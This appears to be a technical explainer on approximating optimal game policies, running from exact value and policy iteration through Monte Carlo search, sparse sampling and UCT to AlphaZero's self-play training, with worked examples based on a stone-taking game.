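# Approximating optimal policies by reinforcement learning from self-play, as in AlphaZero

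## The planning problem and why it cannot be solved exactly

Reinforcement learning from self-play trains a computer program to make good decisions in a game, or in another problem with the same structure. The program plays against itself, and a training procedure adjusts it according to the results. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018 and which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Methods of this kind belong to planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with selecting actions by looking ahead (Silver and Barreto, 2022, *Simulation-based search*). They look for a good approximation to the best way of playing when nobody can compute it exactly.

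"The best way of playing" has an exact meaning, and a very small game is enough to define it.

### A pile of stones

Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile. Whoever takes the last stone wins.

The state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, which here means the number of stones left and whose turn it is. The actions are "take one" and "take two". A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always take one" and "toss a coin" are both policies. A simulator, which theory papers call a generative model, is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and any reward. In this game, it subtracts the stones taken and gives a reward of 1 to a player who empties the pile and −1 to the other player. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss,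 and it has perfect information because both players see the whole pile.

The value of a state is the expected final score from that state, given how both sides will play. Scores here are always those of the player to move. With four stones left and both players tossing coins, that player can expect a score of 1/4. The optimal value assumes best play by both, and it comes from working backwards from the end of the game:

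| Stones left | Score after taking one | Score after taking two | Optimal value | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (wins at once) | not allowed | 1 | one |
| 2 | −1 (leaves 1) | 1 (wins at once) | 1 | two |
| 3 | −1 (leaves 2) | −1 (leaves 1) | −1 | either |
| 4 | 1 (leaves 3) | −1 (leaves 2) | 1 | one |
| 5 | −1 (leaves 4) | 1 (leaves 3) | 1 | two |
| 6 | −1 (leaves 5) | −1 (leaves 4) | −1 | either |

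Every multiple of three is a lost position for the player to move, because the opponent can answer one stone with two and two with one, leaving a multiple of three again. An optimal policy is one that achieves the optimal value from every state. This game has several, since both moves lose with three or six stones.

### Two exact algorithms

The table uses a rule that holds for every game of this type. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) gives the version for games without draws: a position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. With draws or points the same idea becomes an equation. The value of a state is the best, over actions, of the reward minus the opponent's value afterwards:

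V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) − V(f(s, a)) ]

Here s is the state, a is an action, R is the reward and f(s, a) is the state that follows. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) adds a factor to the equation that can discount later rewards, which can be omitted when only the final result counts.

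Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess, such as zero for every state, applying the right-hand side to all states, and repeating with the new values. Each sweep makes the values correct one move further back from the end of the game, so the number of sweeps never needs to exceed the length of the longest possible game, as Boige and colleagues note. Four sweeps are enough for the game with six stones.

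Policy iteration instead starts with a policy, computes the value of every state under it, changes the policy to take whichever action looks best given those values, and repeats. Silver and Barreto state that for a single decision-maker in a fixed environment, no round makes the policy worse in any state, and the policy is optimal after finitely many rounds. With two players, a round can make the policy worse. Suppose both players start with "always take one". With four stones that is the right move, but the first round replaces it with "take two", because an opponent who always takes one will then take one of the last two stones and lose. Against a good opponent, taking two loses. Two more rounds correct the policy for all six piles. The procedure must eventually settle, because the moves for the smallest piles become correct first and every larger pile depends only on smaller ones.

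### Why this fails at scale

Both algorithms visit every state, and most games of interest have far too many states for that. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four, is about the largest familiar game for which a complete table is practical. Böck (2025) counted its 4,531,985,219,092 positions in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*. Boige and colleagues give about 10^22 positions for Hex on a 7×7 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides.

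The chess figure is an estimate based on random sampling. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) describes building a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements that contains every legal position, then drawing two million of them at random. He and several helpers determined whether each one could arise in a real game, and slightly more than one in twenty could. For Go on the standard 19×19 board, the number is exact. Tromp completed the count in 2016, and MathWorld's *Go* prints all 171 digits of the result, about 2.08 × 10^170. This count covers only arrangements of stones, so it understates the number of states under rules that forbid repeating an earlier position, where the state also includes the history of the game.

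Estimating how long one sweep takes requires a processing speed. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that Edax, a strong program for the disc-flipping game Othello, examines about 12 million positions per second for each gigahertz of each processor core. The estimates below assume a million cores at three gigahertz and, generously, that updating one state takes no longer than Edax spends on one position. The table adds Othello, at Takizawa's figure of roughly 10^28 positions, and checkers, for which *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) gives 5 × 10^20.

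| Game | Positions | One sweep on a million cores |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | about an eighth of a second |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | about five months |
| Hex, 7×7 | 10^22 | about nine years |
| Othello | 10^28 | about nine million years |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | about 4 × 10^23 years |
| Go, 19×19 | 2.1 × 10^170 | about 2 × 10^149 years |

Faster hardware would not make the last two rows feasible. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 4 × 10^14 years for chess. The results must also be stored, and even at one bit per position (Hex has no draws), the table for 7×7 Hex would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks.

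The cause is the curse of dimensionality (Silver and Barreto), which means that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. In Böck's counts, adding one row of seven cells to Connect Four raises the number of positions from 4.5 × 10^12 to 1.6 × 10^14, a factor of 36. Efficient encoding can make slightly larger games solvable. Böck solved the standard board in 47 hours on a single core by handling whole sets of positions at once as compressed logical formulas. The finished table takes 89.6 gigabytes, while a plain listing at two bits per position would take more than a terabyte. But this method depends on regularities in the particular game, and no such encoding comes close to making chess or Go solvable. The alternative is to learn from a sample of states instead of visiting all of them.

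### Solved games

Some games have been solved exactly even though they have too many positions to evaluate them all, because one can know how a game ends under best play without knowing the value of every position. The literature distinguishes three degrees of solution, which *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) defines. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the value of the starting position is known, weakly solved when a strategy that achieves this value from the start is also known, and strongly solved when an optimal strategy is known from every legal position. Usage varies slightly, and *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) calls a game weakly solved as soon as the starting value is known.

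It is possible to prove which player wins a game without finding a winning strategy. In the square achievement game, two players take turns claiming cells of an n × n grid, each trying to complete a square. When n is at least 15, a full board always contains a completed square, so the game cannot end in a draw. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy, since an extra cell never hurts. Both players would then win, which is a contradiction. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but the argument doesn't show what it is. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) gives a single explicit strategy that wins on every board from 6×6 up, with a proof checked by a proof assistant. Together with the results for smaller boards, this shows that the first player wins exactly when n is at least 5.

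A weak solution takes much less computation than a strong one because it can leave out many positions. To prove that the first player wins from 100 stones, we need only one winning move for that player in each position that arises, along with every possible reply by the opponent. We can ignore positions that can be reached only through the first player's other moves. In practice, alpha-beta search exploits this by abandoning a line of play as soon as it can no longer affect the result.

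Checkers and Othello are the landmark cases of solved games. Schaeffer and colleagues ran dozens of computers on checkers almost continuously from 1989, and announced in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Part of the groundwork was retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game to build databases of endgames. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, explains this method and credits much of the strength of the champion checkers program Chinook to a database that covered every position with eight pieces.

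Othello is also a draw. Takizawa first had Edax estimate the value of nearly three million early positions, then selected 2,587 whose estimates would prove the draw if they were all correct. Confirming those estimates required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares each. The whole search covered about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or about one in every six or seven billion in the game. Takizawa acknowledges that the result barely qualifies as a weak solution, because some of those midgame positions still take a lot of computation to play correctly.

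No solution published in 2025 or 2026 was on that scale. Besides the square game, the results from those years include Böck's table for Connect Four, which had been known since 1988 to be a win for the first player, and a strong solution of the single-player number puzzle 2048 on a reduced 4×3 board. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports solving, in 92 minutes on 20 cores, a small game with 15,765,750 possible deals. Chess and full-board Go remain unsolved.

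The number of positions is only a rough guide to how hard a game is to solve. Go-Moku, five in a row on a 15×15 board, has around 10^105 positions, yet it was solved in the 1990s because the first player can win by a series of threats that leave the defender hardly any choice.

### Three meanings of "approximately optimal"

When a planning problem cannot feasibly be solved exactly, we can only ask that a policy be approximately optimal. "Approximately optimal" can refer to three different claims, and most arguments for or against a program trained by self-play depend on which of these claims the evidence supports.

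The weakest claim is that the policy is close to optimal in value on average. This is measured by the average regret over a collection of states, where regret is the optimal value lost by playing the policy's move instead of a best move. Boige and colleagues measure this in games where a solver can supply the true values. They rightly separate it from the error in the program's own value estimates, since estimates that are all too high by the same amount look inaccurate but still rank the moves correctly. Both the average regret and the average estimation error depend on which states are included.

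A much stronger claim is that the policy's value is close to optimal at every state. This is very demanding in a game with only wins, draws and losses. At each state, a deterministic policy loses either nothing or at least a full point relative to optimal play, so if it is within a tenth of a point everywhere, it is optimal. A randomized policy can lose a little expected value on each move, but the losses add up. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each move, it could make at least one in about a third of 40-move games.

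A best response is the policy that does best against one fixed opponent. A policy's exploitability is how much more a best response gains against it than optimal play would concede. A policy with low exploitability is hard for anyone to beat, including someone who has studied it, but it may still be far from optimal in states that it never lets the game reach or in states where the opponent has already blundered. For example, nobody can beat Takizawa's Othello player from the starting position, so its exploitability there is zero, but Takizawa does not guarantee that it will punish an opponent's mistake.

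The stones game shows how far apart these claims can be. Suppose a policy plays perfectly except that it takes two stones when four are left. Over piles of 1 to 100, it errs in only one state, where it turns a win into a loss and gives up 2 points, so its average regret is a low 0.02. If it starts a game with 100 stones, a won position, it leaves 99, then 96, and so on down to 6. The opponent can then win by taking two stones, which leaves the policy with four. An opponent who knows about the flaw wins every game this way, and one who tosses coins wins a quarter of them. A perfect solver wins half if it picks at random between moves it rates equally, because with six stones both moves lose against correct play. The Hex solver that Boige and colleagues use also plays arbitrarily once every move loses.

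## Learning a policy by scoring random play

A program that cannot visit every state can still play complete games in a simulator and count who wins. The simplest way to learn a policy needs nothing more than that:

1. Draw a start state from some collection of positions.
2. Make one of the legal moves, then play random moves for both sides until the game ends. This random continuation is a playout.
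3. Score the end: 1 if the player who made the first move won, 0 if that player lost.
4. Repeat this many times for every legal first move, and average the scores for each.
5. Choose the move with the highest average.

Silver and Barreto call this all-action Monte Carlo search. It is one of the oldest forms of search by simulation, and it was enough for superhuman play in Scrabble. On its own, it chooses a move for only one state. To get a policy that also covers unsampled states, one can repeat the five steps from many start states and train a classifier, such as a neural network, to predict the chosen move from the state.

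### How many playouts to run

With wins scored 1 and losses 0, a move's average score is its win rate in random play. By Hoeffding's inequality, if n independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²).

Suppose one move wins 55% of playouts and another wins 50%. The ranking is correct if both averages are within 2.5 percentage points of their true values. The probability that at least one of them is not is at most 4·exp(−2n × 0.025²), which falls to 5% when n is ln(80)/0.00125, or about 3,500 playouts per move. This figure is cautious because the inequality holds for every possible distribution of scores. The usual normal approximation gives about 540. Halving the gap between the moves quadruples either number, but adding more moves increases the playouts needed per move only slowly. Estimating 30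 moves to the same precision takes about 5,700 playouts each.

### When more playouts do not help

The 55% in that calculation is the win rate when both sides go on to play at random, which can be very different from the value under good play. Suppose move A allows the opponent ten replies, of which nine lose for the opponent and one wins. Move B forces a single reply, after which the player chooses between a winning move and a losing one. Under random play, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.5, so the procedure picks A. But with good play on both sides, A loses and B wins. A million playouts per move would estimate both averages to within about 0.0015, which would only make the program more certain to choose A. Chessprogramming wiki's *UCT* describes the same flaw in chess, where a losing move with only one or a few refutations can get the best playout score.

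To fix this, the program applies the same procedure to the later positions. After A, it scores the opponent's ten replies and finds the one that wins. After B, it finds the player's winning move. It then replaces the random moves with these and scores A and B again.

| Play after the first move | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides random | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Only the player improved | 0.9 | 1 |
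| Only the opponent improved | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both sides improved | 0 | 1 |

Improving one side happens to be enough to put B ahead here, but only the last row gives both moves their true values.

The stones game shows the same effect in a milder form. When both players choose moves by coin toss, one can calculate the average scores exactly, and for every pile of up to 13 stones that has a winning move, that move scores best. With 14 stones, however, the losing move, taking one stone, scores 23/2048 on the scale from −1 to 1, while the winning move, taking two, scores 22/2048. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would take about 147 million playouts per move to rank these averages reliably, and that ranking would still favor the losing move. A second round corrects the ranking because both sides now play every pile of up to 13 stones correctly, so taking two from 14 wins every game and taking one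 loses every game.

This is policy iteration with sampled scores in place of exact values, and it takes a lot of computation if the program works out each improved move afresh. If a position offers 30 moves, the game has 50 moves to go and each move gets 100 playouts, one improved move takes up to 150,000 simulator steps, compared with one step for a random move. Nested Monte Carlo search does this computation afresh for each move, running playouts inside playouts, sometimes several levels deep. Silver and Barreto report that it reached superhuman results in Morpion solitaire, a pencil-and-paper puzzle, and that each extra level helped even after allowing for the added computation. Training a policy on the results avoids repeating the search, since the trained policy can supply improved moves with little computation.

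### Choosing a policy from sampled trajectories

Averaging by first move discards much of the information in random games. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) asked how much simulated play is needed to pick a nearly best policy from a restricted class, such as the policies a certain formula can express. Their setting has one decision-maker, who may see only part of the state, so applying it to a game requires fixing the opponent's policy and treating that policy as part of the simulator. The horizon H is the number of steps that count towards the score.

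Trajectory trees let the program score all the policies in a class on the same data. Playing a separate batch of games with each policy would require a number of games proportional to the number of policies. The root of a tree is the start state. The program calls the simulator once for each action at the root, attaches the resulting states as children, and repeats this at every child down to depth H. Any deterministic policy follows one path through the tree, so a single tree provides a score for every policy in the class. The program grows m separate trees, averages each policy's scores over them, and selects the policy with the best average.

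For any one policy, each tree amounts to one ordinary game, because the program could have generated that policy's path first and filled in the rest afterwards. The scores from different trees are therefore independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies. Adding up the failure probabilities of all n policies gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε of the truth if

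m is of the order of (V_max / ε)² · log(n / δ)

where V_max is the largest possible total score. The policy with the best average is then within 2ε of the best in the class.

The number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so even a large class needs relatively few. With scores between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 740 trees are enough to evaluate one policy and about 3,500 are enough for a million. But with two actions and 20 steps, each tree takes about 2.1 million simulator calls, while a single game takes 20. Below roughly 100,000 policies, playing each policy separately would take fewer calls.

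For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of n. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching each possible pattern of actions. For a rule that takes one of two actions depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold, it equals the number of adjustable parameters. The bound on the data needed grows linearly with the VC dimension and exponentially with the horizon, and does not depend on the number of states.

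Kearns and colleagues also give a method for weaker simulators, which can only play random games from the start. The random trajectory method collects such games and, for each policy, averages only those in which every action happens to be the one that the policy would have chosen. In the trap example, the games that match "play B, then the winning move" average 1, where the simple procedure gave B only 0.5. (The score of A would not change until the opponent in the simulator played better.)

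But random play rarely matches a given policy. With two actions and 20 steps, a random sequence agrees with the policy once in 2^20 games, or about once in a million. With 30 actions, it agrees once in 3.5 × 10^29. For a million policies at the same tolerance and confidence, the theorem requires about 59 billion random games of 20 steps with two actions. The number of games grows exponentially with the horizon because random play has to match a good policy by chance at every step.

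*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) replaces the exponential term with a more precise quantity, the spanning capacity of the policy class. This is roughly the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at one step of a deterministic problem. Two policies can reach at most two such pairs, however long the game, while the class of all policies can reach 2^H. A trajectory tree needs only the branches that some policy in the class would follow, so its size is at most H times the spanning capacity. The same paper proves a lower bound that matches this upper bound up to a factor of H and the logarithm of the number of policies.

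Restricting the class can also make the best policy depend on where games start. An optimal policy is best from every state, but a restricted class may contain no such policy. Take a class of two policies for the stones game, "always take one" and "take two whenever possible", against an opponent who tosses coins. From three stones, the first policy wins half its games and the second wins none. From five stones, the first wins a quarter and the second wins them all. Suppose every game starts with either three or five stones. "Always take one" is then the better policy if more than 60% of games start with three, and the worse one if fewer than 60% do. For this reason, Kearns and colleagues fix a start state or, equivalently, a distribution of start states. A policy chosen this way has a guarantee on its average score under that distribution, but not on its score from any particular state that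 games rarely reach.

### Sparse sampling

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) presents a different algorithm, with a guarantee for every state. The algorithm searches ahead from the current state, outputs one action and starts again at the next state, without storing a policy.

The search tries each of k actions C times in the simulator, which gives kC next states, and does the same from each of those down to depth H. States at the bottom get the value zero. Working back up, the search averages the C samples of each action and takes the largest average as the state's value. Because it takes the maximum, it estimates the value of good play and avoids the trap.

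C does not need to grow with the number of states. A few samples may give a very poor picture of where an action can lead, but the search needs only the average value of the outcomes, and Hoeffding-type bounds cover that however many outcomes there are. Errors also shrink on the way up, because the setting multiplies the reward at each later step by a further discount factor γ below 1. For rewards of size at most R_max and a tolerance ε, the theorem uses these quantities:

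λ = ε(1 − γ)² / 4

V_max = R_max / (1 − γ)

H = log_γ(λ / V_max), rounded up

C = (V_max² / λ²) · [ 2H · ln(k·H·V_max² / λ²) + ln(R_max / λ) ]

The resulting policy's value is within ε of optimal at every state, and each decision takes time on the order of (kC)^H.

With a discount of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ is 0.00025 and V_max is 10, so the depth is log(0.000025)/log(0.9), which rounds up to 101 steps. With two actions, the width C is about 8.6 trillion and the tree has more than 10^1336 leaves, whereas Go has about 10^170 positions. The theorem shows that near-optimal play is possible with a running time that does not depend on the number of states, but the tree its formulas prescribe is far too large to build. Sampling less at deeper levels, where errors matter less, reduces the running time to about its square root, which is still far too long here.

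Sparse sampling offers even less in board games such as chess and Go. It saves computation when chance events have a huge number of possible outcomes, because it samples only a few of them. In these games each action leads to exactly one next state, so the algorithm becomes ordinary look-ahead search through all k^H sequences.

No algorithm can remove the exponential in general. To prove this, Kearns and colleagues take a binary tree of depth H and hide a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing on the way down indicates where it is, so any algorithm that has only a simulator needs on the order of 2^H calls to find it. Faster methods must therefore rely on structure in the problem. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) shares one set of sampled next states among all the candidate actions at each step. The number of simulator calls then grows only polynomially with the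 horizon, provided that the shared states adequately represent where every action could lead. Robots with noisy motion can meet this condition, but chess and Go do not, because different moves normally lead to different positions.

### From random playouts in Go to UCT

Go programmers turned to random play because they had no good formula for judging a position. Bernd Brügmann used random playouts in a Go program in the early 1990s. In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a growing tree of positions and named the method Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass goes down the tree, adds a new position at the edge, finishes the game with a playout and updates the average result stored for each position along the path. Moves near the root soon stop being random because the search uses these averages to choose them.

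The remaining question is how to steer. A program that always follows the best average may abandon a good move after a few unlucky playouts, and one that samples all moves equally wastes most of its effort. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, also published in 2006, treat each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In its basic form it selects the move with the highest value of

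average score + √(2 · ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the position and n the number of visits to the move. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the scores were independent draws from a fixed distribution, a move's true mean would exceed this sum with probability at most N^−4. Suppose a position has 1,000 visits. A move with 900 of them and an average of 0.60 gets 0.72, while one with 100 visits and an average of 0.45 gets 0.82, so the search tries the less explored move next.

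In a two-player game, UCT uses the same rule to select the opponent's moves from the opponent's point of view, which corrects the misleading score that random play gives move A. By the time A has 1,000 visits, each of the nine losing replies has had about 11 and the refutation has had the other 900 or so. The average score of A has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.1, and the average of B has risen to about 0.99.

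Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for any finite horizon, UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. They also tested UCT on artificial games in which every move has a hidden number and the sign of the total decides the winner. Plain Monte Carlo search levelled off at a substantial rate of wrong moves, while UCT kept improving. UCT needed about as many simulations as alpha-beta search, on the order of B^(D/2) for B moves per position and D levels. This is the square root of the number of move sequences, but it still grows exponentially with depth. MoGo, a Go program that used UCT, reached master level on the small 9×9 board in 2008.

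A guarantee that holds in the limit doesn't bound how long convergence takes. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem on which UCT performs terribly, and Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the proof and extended it to AlphaZero's selection rule. In this problem, the player faces up to D choices between stopping and going on. With D = 20, stopping at once earns 0.95, stopping one step later earns 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Going on all 20 times earns 1. Going on seems worse the deeper the search looks, so the search keeps returning to the options that stop early.

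For UCT, the number of simulations before it first reaches the best ending grows like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with D. For AlphaZero's rule, with equal priors and an exploration constant of 4, the formula of Orseau and Munos gives at least 2^256 simulations at depth 20, or about 10^77. Trying all 2^20 sequences would take about a million. (The paper prints 2^2048 because it uses natural logarithms where its formula has base-two ones.) Orseau and Munos note that a search that never revisits finished games would avoid this failure, but they also suggest a version without final states, which forces the search to revisit positions. Real games are rarely this misleading throughout, though a deep sacrifice in chess is similar on a small scale, since several moves look bad before the one that justifies them.

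### Three ways to escape the exponential

No method can avoid the exponential on every problem, so each practical one assumes some regularity. One such assumption is that a restricted class of policies contains a good one. A program can then improve a policy by small changes and build only the branches of the trajectory trees that the current policy visits, which makes the computation for each change proportional to the horizon. Kearns and colleagues warn that this can stall. If only one long sequence of actions earns a reward, small changes to a random policy barely change its score, which leaves nothing to guide the improvement. Using a small class also doesn't overcome a long horizon if the policies in it spread out too widely. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) proves that some environments with a simple structure still require data in proportion to the spanning capacity,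 which can be exponential in the horizon.

Another assumption is that early evidence about a move is informative, so the search can concentrate its samples on promising moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári observe that ruling out half the moves at every level of a search to depth D divides the work by 2^D, which is about a million at depth 20. UCT gathers this evidence from scratch in every search. A prior learned from earlier games can guide the search from its first simulation, but it may guide it away from a good move that looks bad.

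The search can also stop early and replace the rest of the game with a learned value. Sparse sampling assigns the leaves of its tree a value of zero, which can be wrong by as much as V_max, so it must search deep to make that error negligible. In the example with a discount of 0.9, leaf values accurate to within 0.1 would reduce the required depth from 101 to 57, and each further tenfold gain in accuracy would remove about 22 more levels. AlphaZero replaces playouts with a learned value, guides the search with a learned prior, and trains both on games it plays using the search.

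## How AlphaZero learns from games against itself

AlphaZero's tree search usually finds better moves than the neural network that guides it would choose alone, which is why the network can learn from the search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe the loop, which starts from a network with random parameters:

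1. Give the current position to the network, which outputs a probability for each move and a value.
2. Run a tree search from that position and count how often it visits each move.
3. Draw a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, play it, and do the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. Score the finished game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Train the network on stored positions, so that its probabilities move towards the visit counts and its values towards the final scores.
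6. Play new games with the updated network.

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its simulator. Besides the rules, it receives only a grid-shaped encoding of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length, according to the AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

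### The network and its two outputs

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written together as θ. AlphaZero's network takes a state s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is the list of priors, one for each move, and v is an estimate of the expected final score for the player to move. A value of 0.2 could mean 60% wins and 40% losses, or 20% wins and 80% draws.

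The input has to describe the whole state, including facts the board doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle and how often the position has already occurred. In the preprint, the input for chess is therefore a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. Of these, 112 show the pieces and repetitions in the current position and the seven before it. The other seven give the side to move, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The output for chess covers 4,672 moves, most of them illegal in any given position, so the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The move encoding doesn't seem to matter much, since a plain list of moves gave almost the same final strength in chess and shogi, with slightly slower training.

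### One simulation of the search

For every move a from every position s in its tree, the search stores the prior P(s, a), the visit count N(s, a) and the average value Q(s, a) of the simulations that went through the move. Each simulation uses and updates these numbers in four stages.

The first stage is to select a path. Starting at the current position, the search repeatedly takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, which is UCT with a prior added. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give it in this form:

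score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and C is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits.

The path ends at a position that is not yet in the tree, or at the end of the game. The search then adds the new position to the tree, with zero visits and an average value of zero for each of its moves.

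The program evaluates the new position by running the network on it once, which gives priors for the moves available there and a value v. If the game is over, the search uses the true score instead of v.

Finally, the search backs up the value along the path. For each move on the way, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average:

Q ← Q + (v − Q) / N

The sign of v changes at every step because the players take turns.

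### A worked example

Suppose a position has three moves, the search has made 16 visits so far, and C is 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the scores are:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Exploration term | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.3 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

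The next simulation takes the second move, although its prior is half that of the first. Suppose it then follows one reply by the opponent to a new position, where the original player is to move and the network gives a value of 0.1. The back-up counts this as −0.1 for the opponent's reply and 0.1 for the second move, so the second move's average falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The move's score is now 0.53, which is still the highest.

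The averages change during a real search, but if they stayed at 0, 0.4 and −0.2, the next 51 simulations after the 16 visits in the table would all take the second move before the first was tried again. After 800 visits, the counts would be 41, 755 and 4. The search never stops trying the weaker moves. Frankston and Howard show the same effect with two slot machines that pay out 60% and 40% of the time. The share of visits that goes to the worse machine shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

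UCT tries every move at least once because its exploration term is infinite for an unvisited move. In PUCT that term is finite and proportional to the prior, so the search can ignore a move entirely. For example, after 800 visits to a position, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.001 has a score of only 0.028, so the search still passes over it if another move has an average value of 0.1. This keeps AlphaZero from wasting simulations on the many bad moves in a chess position, but it can also miss a good move that has a very low prior. During training, the program adds random noise to the priors at the root so that such moves are sometimes tried.

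### Values in place of playouts

AlphaZero uses no random playouts. OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, describes three changes from ordinary MCTS: a value network replaces the playouts, a policy network replaces equal priors, and PUCT replaces UCT. Some descriptions of the AlphaZero family still mention playouts for board games, which is true of the original AlphaGo but not of AlphaZero. The search is still called "Monte Carlo", although nothing in it needs to be random once the network is fixed and the root noise is off.

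A playout shows only how a game ends under weak play, which is why even exact averages favored the losing move with 14 stones. The network's value summarizes many earlier games in which both players used the search, so it reflects much better play. But its errors are systematic. Running the network again on the same position gives the same wrong number, and only searching beyond that position can correct it.

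Averaging reduces errors that differ between positions. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues contrast their search with alpha-beta, which passes the value of the best line for both sides up the tree and so tends to carry the largest errors to the root. Suppose 100 positions are all worth exactly 0 and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average estimate will typically be off by about 0.02, while the largest will be around 0.5. Errors cancel less well in a real tree, because neighboring positions look alike and the network is likely to misjudge them in the same direction.

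### From visit counts to a training target

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. It then divides the visit counts at the root by their total to get a probability for each candidate move, usually written π. In the worked example, 41, 755 and 4 visits become 0.051, 0.944 and 0.005. AlphaZero draws its move at random from these probabilities, which gives the games variety. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

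At the end of the game, the program stores a record (s, π, z) for each position, where z is the final score for the player to move in that position. In the example, if that player won, the record is the position, the target (0.051, 0.944, 0.005) and a score of 1.

The target for the priors does not depend on which move the program played or on who won. If the program played the first move and lost, π would still put 94% on the second. The search has already compared the moves, so the program does not have to infer their quality from wins and losses. The value target is much cruder, because every position in which the eventual winner was to move gets a score of 1, even if that player was losing until the opponent blundered. One game is therefore weak evidence about any one position, and the network has to average over many games. The preprint reports 44 million training games for chess, 24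 million for shogi and 21 million for Go.

Playing and training happen at the same time. In OpenSpiel's version, a group of "actors" plays games and sends them to a "learner". The learner keeps the most recent games in a fixed-size store, trains the network on random samples from it, and sends the updated network back to the actors.

### The loss function

The training procedure adjusts θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. For one stored position, it is

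l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves.

The first term is the squared error of the value v. Suppose players win 60% of games from positions like this one and lose the other 40%. A prediction of 1 would have an average squared error of 1.6, a prediction of 0 an error of 1, and a prediction of 0.2 an error of 0.96, the lowest possible. The term is smallest when v equals the average score, so the network learns to predict the expected score rather than the winner.

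The second term is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the priors. It penalizes the network for giving a low probability to moves that the search visited often. In the worked example, the old priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a cross-entropy of 1.17. If the priors matched the visit shares exactly, it would be 0.23. The cross-entropy can reach zero only if the search puts all its visits on one move.

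The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c (unrelated to the C in PUCT). It discourages large parameters, which makes it harder for the network to memorize individual positions.

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss over a batch of positions, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that loss. AlphaZero's training used 700,000 such steps with 4,096 positions each, for a total of about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats.

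### Why the loop improves the policy

Before training, the network's values are noise. Learning starts from the end of the game, where the search uses true scores. For example, an untrained network might give equal priors and a value of 0 everywhere in the stones game. With two stones left, ten simulations and C = 1, the first simulation adds the root to the tree, one takes a single stone, and the other eight take both stones and win. The training target already gives the winning move a probability of 89%.

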